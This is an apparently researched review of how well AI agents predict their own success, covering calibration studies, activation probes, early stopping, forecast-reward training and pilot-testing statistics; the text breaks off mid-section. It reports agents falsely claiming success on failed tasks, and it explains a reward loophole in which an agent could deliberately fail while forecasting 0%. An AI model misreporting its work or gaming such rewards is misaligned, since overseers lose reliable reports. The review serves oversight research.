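Unlike coding tasks, data analysis often has no tests that settle whether the work succeeded, so the concern is whether a conclusion would hold if the analysis were redone. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read an analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated at 0.34 with the actual share when the data held a real pattern, but only at 0.18 when the data held none, which is when a conclusion deserves the most suspicion.

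### Asking for bugs

The third row for each model in the table comes from reviewers who were told to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one case, an agent wrote a one-line patch to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results, but the patch failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after reading further and finding that a later function would leave the new field out of the response.

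Across all the tasks, this prompt cut calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

A prompt could improve calibration by helping the reviewer find real faults, in which case forecasts should fall further on the patches that fail. It could also just lower every forecast, which improves calibration when most patches are bad. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how far forecasts fell on successful and failed patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so the prompt had not helped the model find faults. Rescaling, which takes no extra run of the agent, had improved this model's calibration far more. For Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts fell by 8 points on successes and 16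 on failures, and for Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. These gaps suggest that the two models did find real faults, although chance could explain either gap (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18).

The uniform drop in predicted success helped here because the agents failed most of the time. If the prompt were reused on an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and accurately predicts this, the same drop would make its forecasts worse.

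### Forecasts partway through

If an agent's doubts grew as an attempt went wrong, an operator could stop the attempt before it did much damage. Kaddour and colleagues looked for growing doubt in the forecasts agents made during each attempt. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the mean forecast chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

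They call this "cold feet". It was close to useless as a warning, because confidence also fell on attempts that later succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so a rule that stopped attempts after a large drop would have picked out the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway point, though the model remained highly overconfident.

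When the same models reviewed the finished patches, their forecasts went back up. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast rose from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61%. The attempts can't explain a change that large. The reviewer partway through read a transcript that included false starts, and its prompt told it to consider signs of confusion, whereas the final reviewer saw a tidy patch.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself, after every command it ran, whether it would succeed. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude configurations 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of repairs to real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task. Every configuration was overconfident, even though the instructions said the agent would be judged on the accuracy of its forecasts and not on whether it fixed the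 problem.

All the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models got better at telling success from failure in the first few steps, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. But their confidence also kept rising slowly on the tasks they would fail, and by the late steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Several of them recovered when the researchers asked for a last estimate after submission. Most of the OpenAI models improved steadily, but only four of the ten configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at telling success from failure after the work than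 after the first step.

Claude's confidence fell during the work in one study and rose in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and wording, and the forecaster was an outside reader in one and the agent doing the work in the other. Neither pattern would be a safe rule for deciding when to interrupt an agent.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in long information-seeking tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another. Uncertainty early in the task didn't predict failure. Stated confidence became much more informative after the agent's final change of direction, but the agent can't tell mid-task which change will be its last.

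Agents in simulated physical environments do better on this point. *EmbodiedMonitor*, from November 2026, tested eight models on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices, from waving a hand to chores with several ordered steps. Before acting, the agent listed the requirements it would have met by the end and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. It did the same during the task and again afterwards. Since the agents nearly always expected to meet every requirement, the probability they gave before acting is close to a forecast of success.

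| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
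| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

These models distinguished their successes from their failures far better than the coding agents of February 2026, but that is weak evidence of nine months of progress. A test set that mixes waving with multi-step chores is easy to sort by difficulty, and AUROCs from different sets of tasks are hard to compare. Some of the overconfidence is also excusable, because in about half of the runs the simulator introduced an accident that the agent could hardly have predicted, such as making it drop what it was holding.

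Forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task went on. The agents revised them in only 12.5% of consecutive reports, but accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points when they did. Their estimates of how much they had already done became less accurate, and late in a task all eight models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 points. For an agent partway through something irreversible, overestimating progress may be more dangerous than misjudging the final outcome, because the agent usually takes the next step on the assumption that the earlier ones worked.

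### Do newer models forecast better?

Barkan and colleagues expected newer and more capable models to predict their own success more accurately, but found only partial support for this. In their simplest experiment, they showed each model 1,140 short Python exercises from a benchmark called BigCodeBench and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They warned the model that overestimating itself could lead to a very serious mistake, and turned off hidden reasoning so that it couldn't solve the exercise before forecasting.

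Every model was overconfident, and most ranked the exercises better than chance. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve as well. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. Claude's improvement was partly catching up, since most Claude models still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models. In the SWE-bench experiment, where the researchers could leave reasoning on, the reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and sometimes did worse.

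*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) finds a clear gap between large and small models in how accurately they predict their own success. It compares GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks were command-line work, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Each model made its prediction from the task description alone, then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much more reliable estimate of its success rate than a single try.

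| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task involving authentication over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

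GLM-5.2 does best here, partly because its higher success rate limits how overconfident it can be. An agent that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 points, while one that succeeds 55% of the time can be overconfident by up to 45. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were each overconfident by about half the maximum possible for their success rates. Claims that overconfidence shrinks as models improve should be read with the same caution, because overconfidence will fall if agents succeed more often, even if they get no better at predicting which attempts will fail.

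Looking at failures alone is therefore useful, as *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) did. Its agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot and ended each attempt by declaring success or failure, while a hidden checker recorded the actual outcome. Each configuration made 75 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, failed 20 times. It correctly reported 14 of those failures, wrongly claimed success in 3, and ran out of budget before reporting anything in the other 3. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's own software, failed 38 times. It reported failure in 14 of those cases and claimed success in 13. When GPT-6 Astra claimed success, it was right 54 times out of 57 (95%), compared with 36 out of 49 (73%) for Claude Opus 5. The figure for Opus 5 was also 73% when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

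GPT-6 Astra's record is the best in any of these studies. Its high success rate doesn't explain this, because the model also recognized most of its failures. But the record is based on only 20 failures, and the agent made its claims after acting, when it could look at the scene. The claims are therefore closer to checks on finished work than to forecasts, and they don't help when an action is irreversible.

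The stronger model in a family does not reliably judge itself better. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 outperformed the nominally higher-ranked GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at the tasks and at judging their own progress. Terra's calibration error before acting was less than half of Sol's.

### When agents underrate themselves

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case of an agent that underestimates its own work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed, without seeing the tests, what score out of 100 their version would get. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for some versions that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted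 86 for each of two versions that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

This may be less of a reversal than it seems. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often guessed close to 80 regardless of their actual scores. Opus 5 scored nearly 97 on average on these tasks, so an agent that still guessed in the 80s would go from overrating its work to underrating it just by getting better at the work. Opus 5's guess was also far too high on the task where a warning would have been most useful. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, both guessed about 70, but they scored 7 and 14.5. The two generations aren't fully comparable, because the older models gave their guess at the end of the task and the newer ones gave theirs in reply to a follow-up question.

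The same study shows how a fixed guess can look like self-knowledge. When asked how long the rebuilding would take, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to answer about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because it happened to take 85 minutes on average. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so it had overestimated by a factor of four.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), agents built on Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude were all underconfident when predicting football matches. The teams they favoured won more often than the agents predicted, with calibration errors of 0.07 to 0.12. Favourites at that tournament also won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied, so some of the underconfidence was probably due to luck. An agent might also be biased about its own prospects in a way that it isn't about a football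 team's. But the result counts against the idea that language models always state high confidence.

A model can be both underconfident and overconfident within a single task. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, several models, notably Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, were underconfident when they reported that an action had changed nothing. They were right less often when they reported progress, but their confidence did not drop accordingly.

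The available evidence suggests that agents are underconfident less often than they are overconfident. In *CodeActionBench*, GPT-6 Astra and the two versions of Claude Opus 5 wrongly declared failure in two of their 126 successes.

### Why agents overestimate their chances

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch anchors the reviewer, who then judges how sensible the code looks and stops considering how hard the task was. In one of their examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. The later reviewer saw a coherent patch and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

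If anchoring were the problem, prompting reviewers to look for bugs should weaken it and improve discrimination. Discrimination did improve for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not for GPT-5.2-Codex. Anchoring can't be the main source of overconfidence, though, because forecasts made before there was a patch were just as inflated. A better test of anchoring would show reviewers patches that differ in polish but not in correctness, which none of these studies did.

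Another proposal is that some models are reluctant to express doubt. Kaddour and colleagues infer this from Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99% before starting work, but they don't test it, and the same model's estimate fell to 67% when it read a half-finished attempt. If reluctance were the only cause, we would also expect agents to state high odds and then act as though they didn't believe them. But when Barkan and colleagues let models accept or refuse paid tasks, the models' choices mostly followed the odds they had stated. This suggests that the stated odds reflect whatever the models use to decide.

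*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a third explanation, that an agent that has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. This would fit the Claude Sonnet models whose confidence gradually rose as they worked, and the observation by Oh and colleagues that stated confidence inflates as an agent's context grows. It doesn't fit the coding study of February 2026, where the forecasters were badly overconfident even though they hadn't committed to anything. The explanation is an interpretation of the results, and the paper didn't test it with a separate experiment.

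Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's patches on a small sample of 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. The simplest explanation is that GPT's patches were better, since they had also passed more often in the main experiment. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

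The best-supported explanation is that agents misread what has just happened and base their forecasts on the mistake. *EmbodiedMonitor* could check this because the simulator records the true state after every action. In one run, the agent was supposed to eat some bread but dropped it. The agent saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had made progress, reasoning that it had probably finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger level hadn't changed. In another, the agent ate an aubergine and counted it as the bread. When agents revised their forecasts after false progress of this kind, the share of the task they expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and forecast accuracy fell by 27.

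## Can an agent learn to forecast its own failures?

The agents in the previous section had no special training in forecasting. A developer who records an agent's forecasts and their outcomes can use that record to improve later forecasts. The easiest way is to correct the agent's numbers without changing the agent.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

*EmbodiedMonitor* also used Platt scaling, which passes each forecast $q$ through the S-shaped curve $\sigma(a\,\mathrm{logit}(q)+b)$. The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected forecasts fit past outcomes as closely as possible.

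Isotonic regression picks the best-fitting correction that never reverses the order of two forecasts, without assuming an S-shape. Suppose an agent forecast 60%, 70% and 80% for a hundred tasks each, and succeeded at 30%, 20% and 50% of them. The first two success rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools those tasks and corrects both 60% and 70% to 25%. It corrects 80% to 50%. This flexibility requires more data, because with only a few tasks the method also fits chance variation in the results.

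Both methods can correct overconfidence. If an agent states 95% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, correction would stop it from committing to a task that requires 90% confidence.

Platt scaling can't improve discrimination, because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts. If an agent forecasts a higher chance of success on a task it will fail than on one it will complete, isotonic regression can make the two forecasts equal, which may raise AUROC slightly, but it can't rank the successful task higher.

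In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) measured an agent's confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the words of its last step, then applied temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.14, while AUROC stayed at 0.61. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.69 but was still 0.44, probably because temperature scaling can pull a forecast towards 50% but never past it, so it can't correct an agent that states 80% and succeeds 10% of the time.

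A forecaster needs information beyond the original number to tell successes from failures more reliably. Zhang and colleagues trained a second predictor on 48 measurements of how the word probabilities varied over the whole attempt, which raised AUROC on GPQA to 0.71. But those measurements are only available after the attempt is finished, which is too late if the task is irreversible.

### Reading the model's internal state

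A language model processes text as lists of numbers called activations, which each layer passes to the next. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, based on the model's activations after it reads the question and before it produces the first word of the answer.

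They averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the averages gives a direction $w$, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that direction:

$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. They found $w$ with general trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models. The text-only predictor also learned from trivia, but it saw the wording of the question and nothing from inside the model.

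| Questions | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On factual questions, the activations contained information about the model's chances of answering correctly that was not reflected in its stated confidence. For the other five models, the text-only predictor was slightly better than the probe on trivia but much worse on most new subjects. Just 160 training questions were enough to find a fairly reliable direction for the probe.

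The last row is the discouraging one for agents, because no model's probe scored above about 0.60 on maths word problems, which take several steps of reasoning, as most agents' tasks do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a related problem with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When the model reasoned at length before answering, a linear probe read before the reasoning began had an AUROC of 0.64, and a more flexible probe had 0.76. The linear probe therefore missed some of the information that was there. But the flexible probe was worse than the linear one at predicting success rates, so some of the information may have been harder for either probe to recover. A probe read before the reasoning starts also can't detect mistakes that the model makes later.

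### Stopping failing attempts early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed the agent repeatedly as it worked. They tested three small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a probe read the activations at the end of the agent's latest action and scored the risk of failure. If the score exceeded that round's threshold, the software ended the attempt.

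A system like this can also end attempts that would have succeeded, and the losses add up over the rounds. If two checks each pass 98% of the good attempts, together they pass between 96% and 98%, depending on whether they stop the same ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set all the thresholds together:

1. They chose a target, such as keeping 90% of the attempts that would succeed.
2. For each round, they considered survival rates from 85% to 100%. They set the threshold for each rate so that, with 95% confidence, at least that share of good attempts would pass.
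3. They simulated all 46,656 combinations of survival rates on separate tasks, discarded any that missed the overall target plus a margin of two percentage points, and picked the one that saved the most computation.
4. If no combination qualified, the system stopped nothing.

With a 90% target, this saved between 25% and 60% of the text the agents would have generated, depending on the model and environment. The best single check saved between 3% and 40%. With a 95% target, the savings were 14% to 45%. A stricter guarantee requires more data. To certify with 95% confidence that the system keeps 99% of good attempts, a developer needs 299 fresh successful attempts, and the system must keep all of them.

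However, this guarantee limits only how many successful attempts the system stops, not how many failing ones it lets continue. For irreversible tasks, the second error matters more, as when a failed migration loses nine times what a successful one gains. A developer could instead set the thresholds using failed attempts, so that the checks catch a chosen share of failures, but this would also stop more attempts that would have succeeded. Even then, stopping helps only if the agent hasn't already done the damage in its first few rounds.

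### A hard task or a bad attempt?

A probe can score well at predicting failure without detecting anything about the current attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two repairs to Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent solved one repair in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first repair a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.90, but its AUROC within either repair is 0.5, no better than chance, because all ten attempts get the same forecast.

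Researchers usually calculate AUROC over many tasks at once. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs of attempts used to calculate it involved different tasks or different agents. When they compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictions were close to chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Probes on two open models had average AUROCs of 0.51. For 67,074 coding attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a predictor based on the agent's visible behaviour stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, although its AUROC calculated the usual way was about 0.67.

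For agents built on Llama 3 models, prediction improved as attempts went on, with the same-task AUROC rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The AUROC was also higher for weaker agents. Among 17 models working in ten domains, it was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this doesn't prove that better agents fail less predictably, but it gives no reason to expect the difficulty of predicting failures to disappear as agents improve.

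These results don't contradict the savings in computation that Ruan and colleagues measured. Their probes had AUROCs of up to 0.86 after the first round, but that figure pools different tasks, so much of it may come from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Abandoning a hopeless task still saves as much computation as abandoning a hopeless attempt. Their agents were also small, and small agents' failures seem to be easier to spot.

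Knowing which tasks are hard is useful in itself. In a replay of recorded attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens (pieces of words), choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. In another replay, adding early stopping to this kind of selection brought no further gain. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that a monitor in that setting would need a same-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 to be worth using, but the early monitors they tested had 0.50 to 0.55. Their estimate concerns wasted computation, so a less accurate monitor could be worth using where a failure destroys a database.

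### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training can change the forecasts themselves, for instance by rewarding an agent with one minus the Brier score of its forecast. If its true chance of success is $p$ and it states $c$, its expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned}E[R]&=1-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2\\&=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2.\end{aligned}$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, so the agent does best by stating $c=p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

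On its own, this reward has a loophole, because the agent also influences $p$. An agent that fails on purpose and forecasts 0% earns as much as one that is certain to succeed and forecasts 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and pays

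$$R=Y-(q-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest forecast, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should still look for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper rule works here. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared gap, an honest forecast on a 50% answer would earn −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with a 0% forecast would earn 0.

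Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, left the model with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Training with RLCR gave a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62%, compared with 63% for ordinary training). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21, which is much worse than on HotpotQA but about half that of the untrained model. Its AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA.

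### Training an agent on final outcomes

RLCR scores a single answer. An agent's individual steps are harder to score, because many different actions can lead to success. Hathidara therefore scores the forecast at every step against the outcome of the whole attempt. Each time the agent acts, it also states its chance of eventually succeeding. During training it makes six attempts at each task, and the outcome $Y$ of an attempt becomes the label for all its steps. Training then reinforces or discourages each step according to

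$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r),$$

where $r$ is mainly the reward for an accurate forecast, and the bars denote averages over the six attempts. A step therefore gets credit for belonging to a successful attempt and for carrying a good forecast.

Hathidara first tried a simpler version on recordings of an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld (simulated household chores), TextWorld (text games) and WebShop. AUROC rose in all three environments. Step number and output length can predict success by themselves, so the last two columns show the AUROC after controlling for them.

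| Environment | Before training | After training | Before, adjusted | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps. Six different scoring formulas gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, from 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 when training didn't reward forecasts. At least two of the six weren't proper, but AUROC doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low, so these results don't show that properness is unimportant.

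Next, Hathidara trained the agent as it worked in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But as Hathidara acknowledges, much of the gain in calibration came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer, and the agent's average forecast of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a forecaster that predicted 5% at every step would have scored about the same.

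AUROC shows whether the agent learned anything more, but identifying what it learned takes Hathidara's restricted comparisons. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. If those attempts are also compared at the same step, the result reflects only how well the agent predicts the outcome of each attempt.

| Forecasts compared | Steps | Untrained | Trained (four versions) |
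|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempts | First three | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Any attempts | First only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Task averages | First three | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Same task | First three | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task | First only | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Same task and same step | All | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training improved the agent's forecasts most clearly at the first step. The untrained agent began almost every task with a forecast near 50% and separated hard tasks from easy ones only after seeing the results of its first actions. The trained agent could separate them from the start. It didn't get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and no version met the standard Hathidara had set in advance for doing so.

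In TextWorld, same-task AUROC over the first three steps improved by 0.07 between matched tasks. But an agent trained only to state its forecasts in the right format had about the same AUROC as the fully trained one, so the forecasting reward may not have caused the improvement.

### Using the forecast before committing

An agent deciding whether to take on a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed at tasks like this one, and training improved that judgement. The improvement came at the first step, before a live migration has changed anything, so it also suits irreversible tasks. Training didn't help the agent choose tasks once it had seen the results of a few actions. When Hathidara used the average forecast over the first three steps to choose which half of the tasks to attempt, the trained agents succeeded at 35% to 36% of the chosen tasks and the untrained agent at 36%. The agent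 states its first forecast in the same message as its first action, so the surrounding software would have to read the forecast before carrying out the action.

The same forecast would be poor at detecting failures during the task. An agent that correctly forecast its 90% success rate on the Django repair would still fail one time in ten, and the forecast wouldn't identify which attempt was bad. If a 10% risk is too high, asking the agent for its confidence more often won't reduce it. The operator would have to inspect the result of a rehearsal, make the failure less damaging, or not let the agent commit.

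### Larger models and unfamiliar conditions

Damani et al. and Hathidara trained small models, and the evidence is weaker for larger ones. When Hathidara repeated the ALFWorld training with a 14-billion-parameter model, its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance.

Larger models without this training have much room to improve. Oh and colleagues tried to predict when GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.5 would succeed at simulated customer service for a shop and a telephone company. Predictions based on the models' stated confidence and word probabilities had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. Training might help such models more than small ones, since the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked most consistently on their largest model. But that probe predicted which questions a model could answer, and the 17-model comparison suggests that predicting the outcome of a single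 attempt may get harder as agents improve.

A company that rents a frontier model also has fewer ways to predict the agent's failures, because it usually can't read the model's activations and many providers don't reveal word probabilities. It can still use its own records of past results to correct the agent's stated forecasts, or train a separate model to predict failures from the agent's visible behavior.

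Such a predictor may be poorly calibrated for a new agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained one on the work of some coding agents and applied it to others. For most pairs of new agents, its calibration errors were similar, with a median difference of 2 percentage points when it predicted success and 4 when it predicted failure. But it was persistently about 14 points too confident that gpt-5-mini would succeed and 11 points too confident that claude-opus-4.6 would fail, even after Cao adjusted for differences in overall success rates. A second benchmark didn't confirm either error. The predictor was never confident enough on that benchmark to forecast success, so the first error couldn't be tested. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore check the old correction against some of the new model's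 own attempts before relying on it.

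## How many pilot attempts show that an agent is reliable?

An operator who doesn't trust an agent's forecasts can count its results instead. Suppose the agent completes 30 pilot migrations without a failure. If it fails a share $q$ of such migrations and the pilots are independent of each other, its chance of passing $n$ of them in a row is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

An agent that fails half the time would almost never pass 30. But an agent that fails 5% of the time would pass 30 in a row 21% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't rule that agent out. By convention, statisticians rule out only the failure rates that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-q)^n=0.05$ gives

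$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

If an agent succeeds in all $n=30$ pilot attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, $q$, is 9.5%. Setting $q=0.01$ gives $n=298.1$, so it takes 299 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence, that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. For small failure rates, $q$ is approximately $3/n$. A single failure considerably increases the number of attempts needed.

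| Success rate to show | Pilots needed with no failures | Pilots needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Good agents often fail these tests too. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 299 pilots in a row. The chance is 22% for an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time and 74% for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

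Exposing a bad agent is much easier than certifying a reliable one. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 3% chance of passing five pilots in a row, and one that succeeds 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of failing three or more of the five. Five pilots can therefore reveal incompetence, but five passes are still consistent with any failure rate up to 45%, so they can't certify that failures are rare. Certification also isn't worthwhile for a single migration at the earlier loss of 0.1 per pilot, because 29 pilots would lose more than the migration could gain.

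### What the operator already knows

In the earlier worked example, three passes were enough to raise the agent's chance of success to 95% because, unlike in the arithmetic here, the agent already knew it was either 98% or 50% reliable. The passes nearly ruled out 50%, and the example allowed nothing in between.

A more common starting point is a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over every success rate $p$ in proportion to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, $a$ becomes $a+s$ and $b$ becomes $b+f$, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

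$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}.$$

The starting values therefore act like a record of earlier attempts. Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely, while Beta(19, 1) might suit an operator who has seen similar agents succeed about 95% of the time.

| Starting belief | Chance of success after 3 passes | Chance of success after 30 passes | Failure rate still possible after 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
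| Beta(1, 1) | 80% | 97% | 9.2% |
| Beta(19, 1) | 96% | 98% | 5.9% |
| Either 98% or 50% reliable | 95% | 98% | 2% |

The last column gives the failure rate that the operator can be 95% sure the agent doesn't exceed. With Beta(1, 1), this rate is close to the 9.5% from the first calculation, and showing 99% reliability takes 298 straight successes instead of 299. A stronger starting belief further reduces the number of pilot attempts needed, but only if the earlier record applies to this agent and this task.

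An agent making a single decision often needs fewer pilot attempts, because its expected payoff depends on its average chance of success. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, 98 straight passes bring that average to 99%. There is still a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1%, which would matter to an operator who had promised customers a lower rate.

### When to stop testing

It is wasteful to fix the number of pilots in advance if the agent fails the first three. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets the tester look at the result after every trial. To tell a 99% agent from a 90% agent, the tester calculates how much more likely the record is for the better one:

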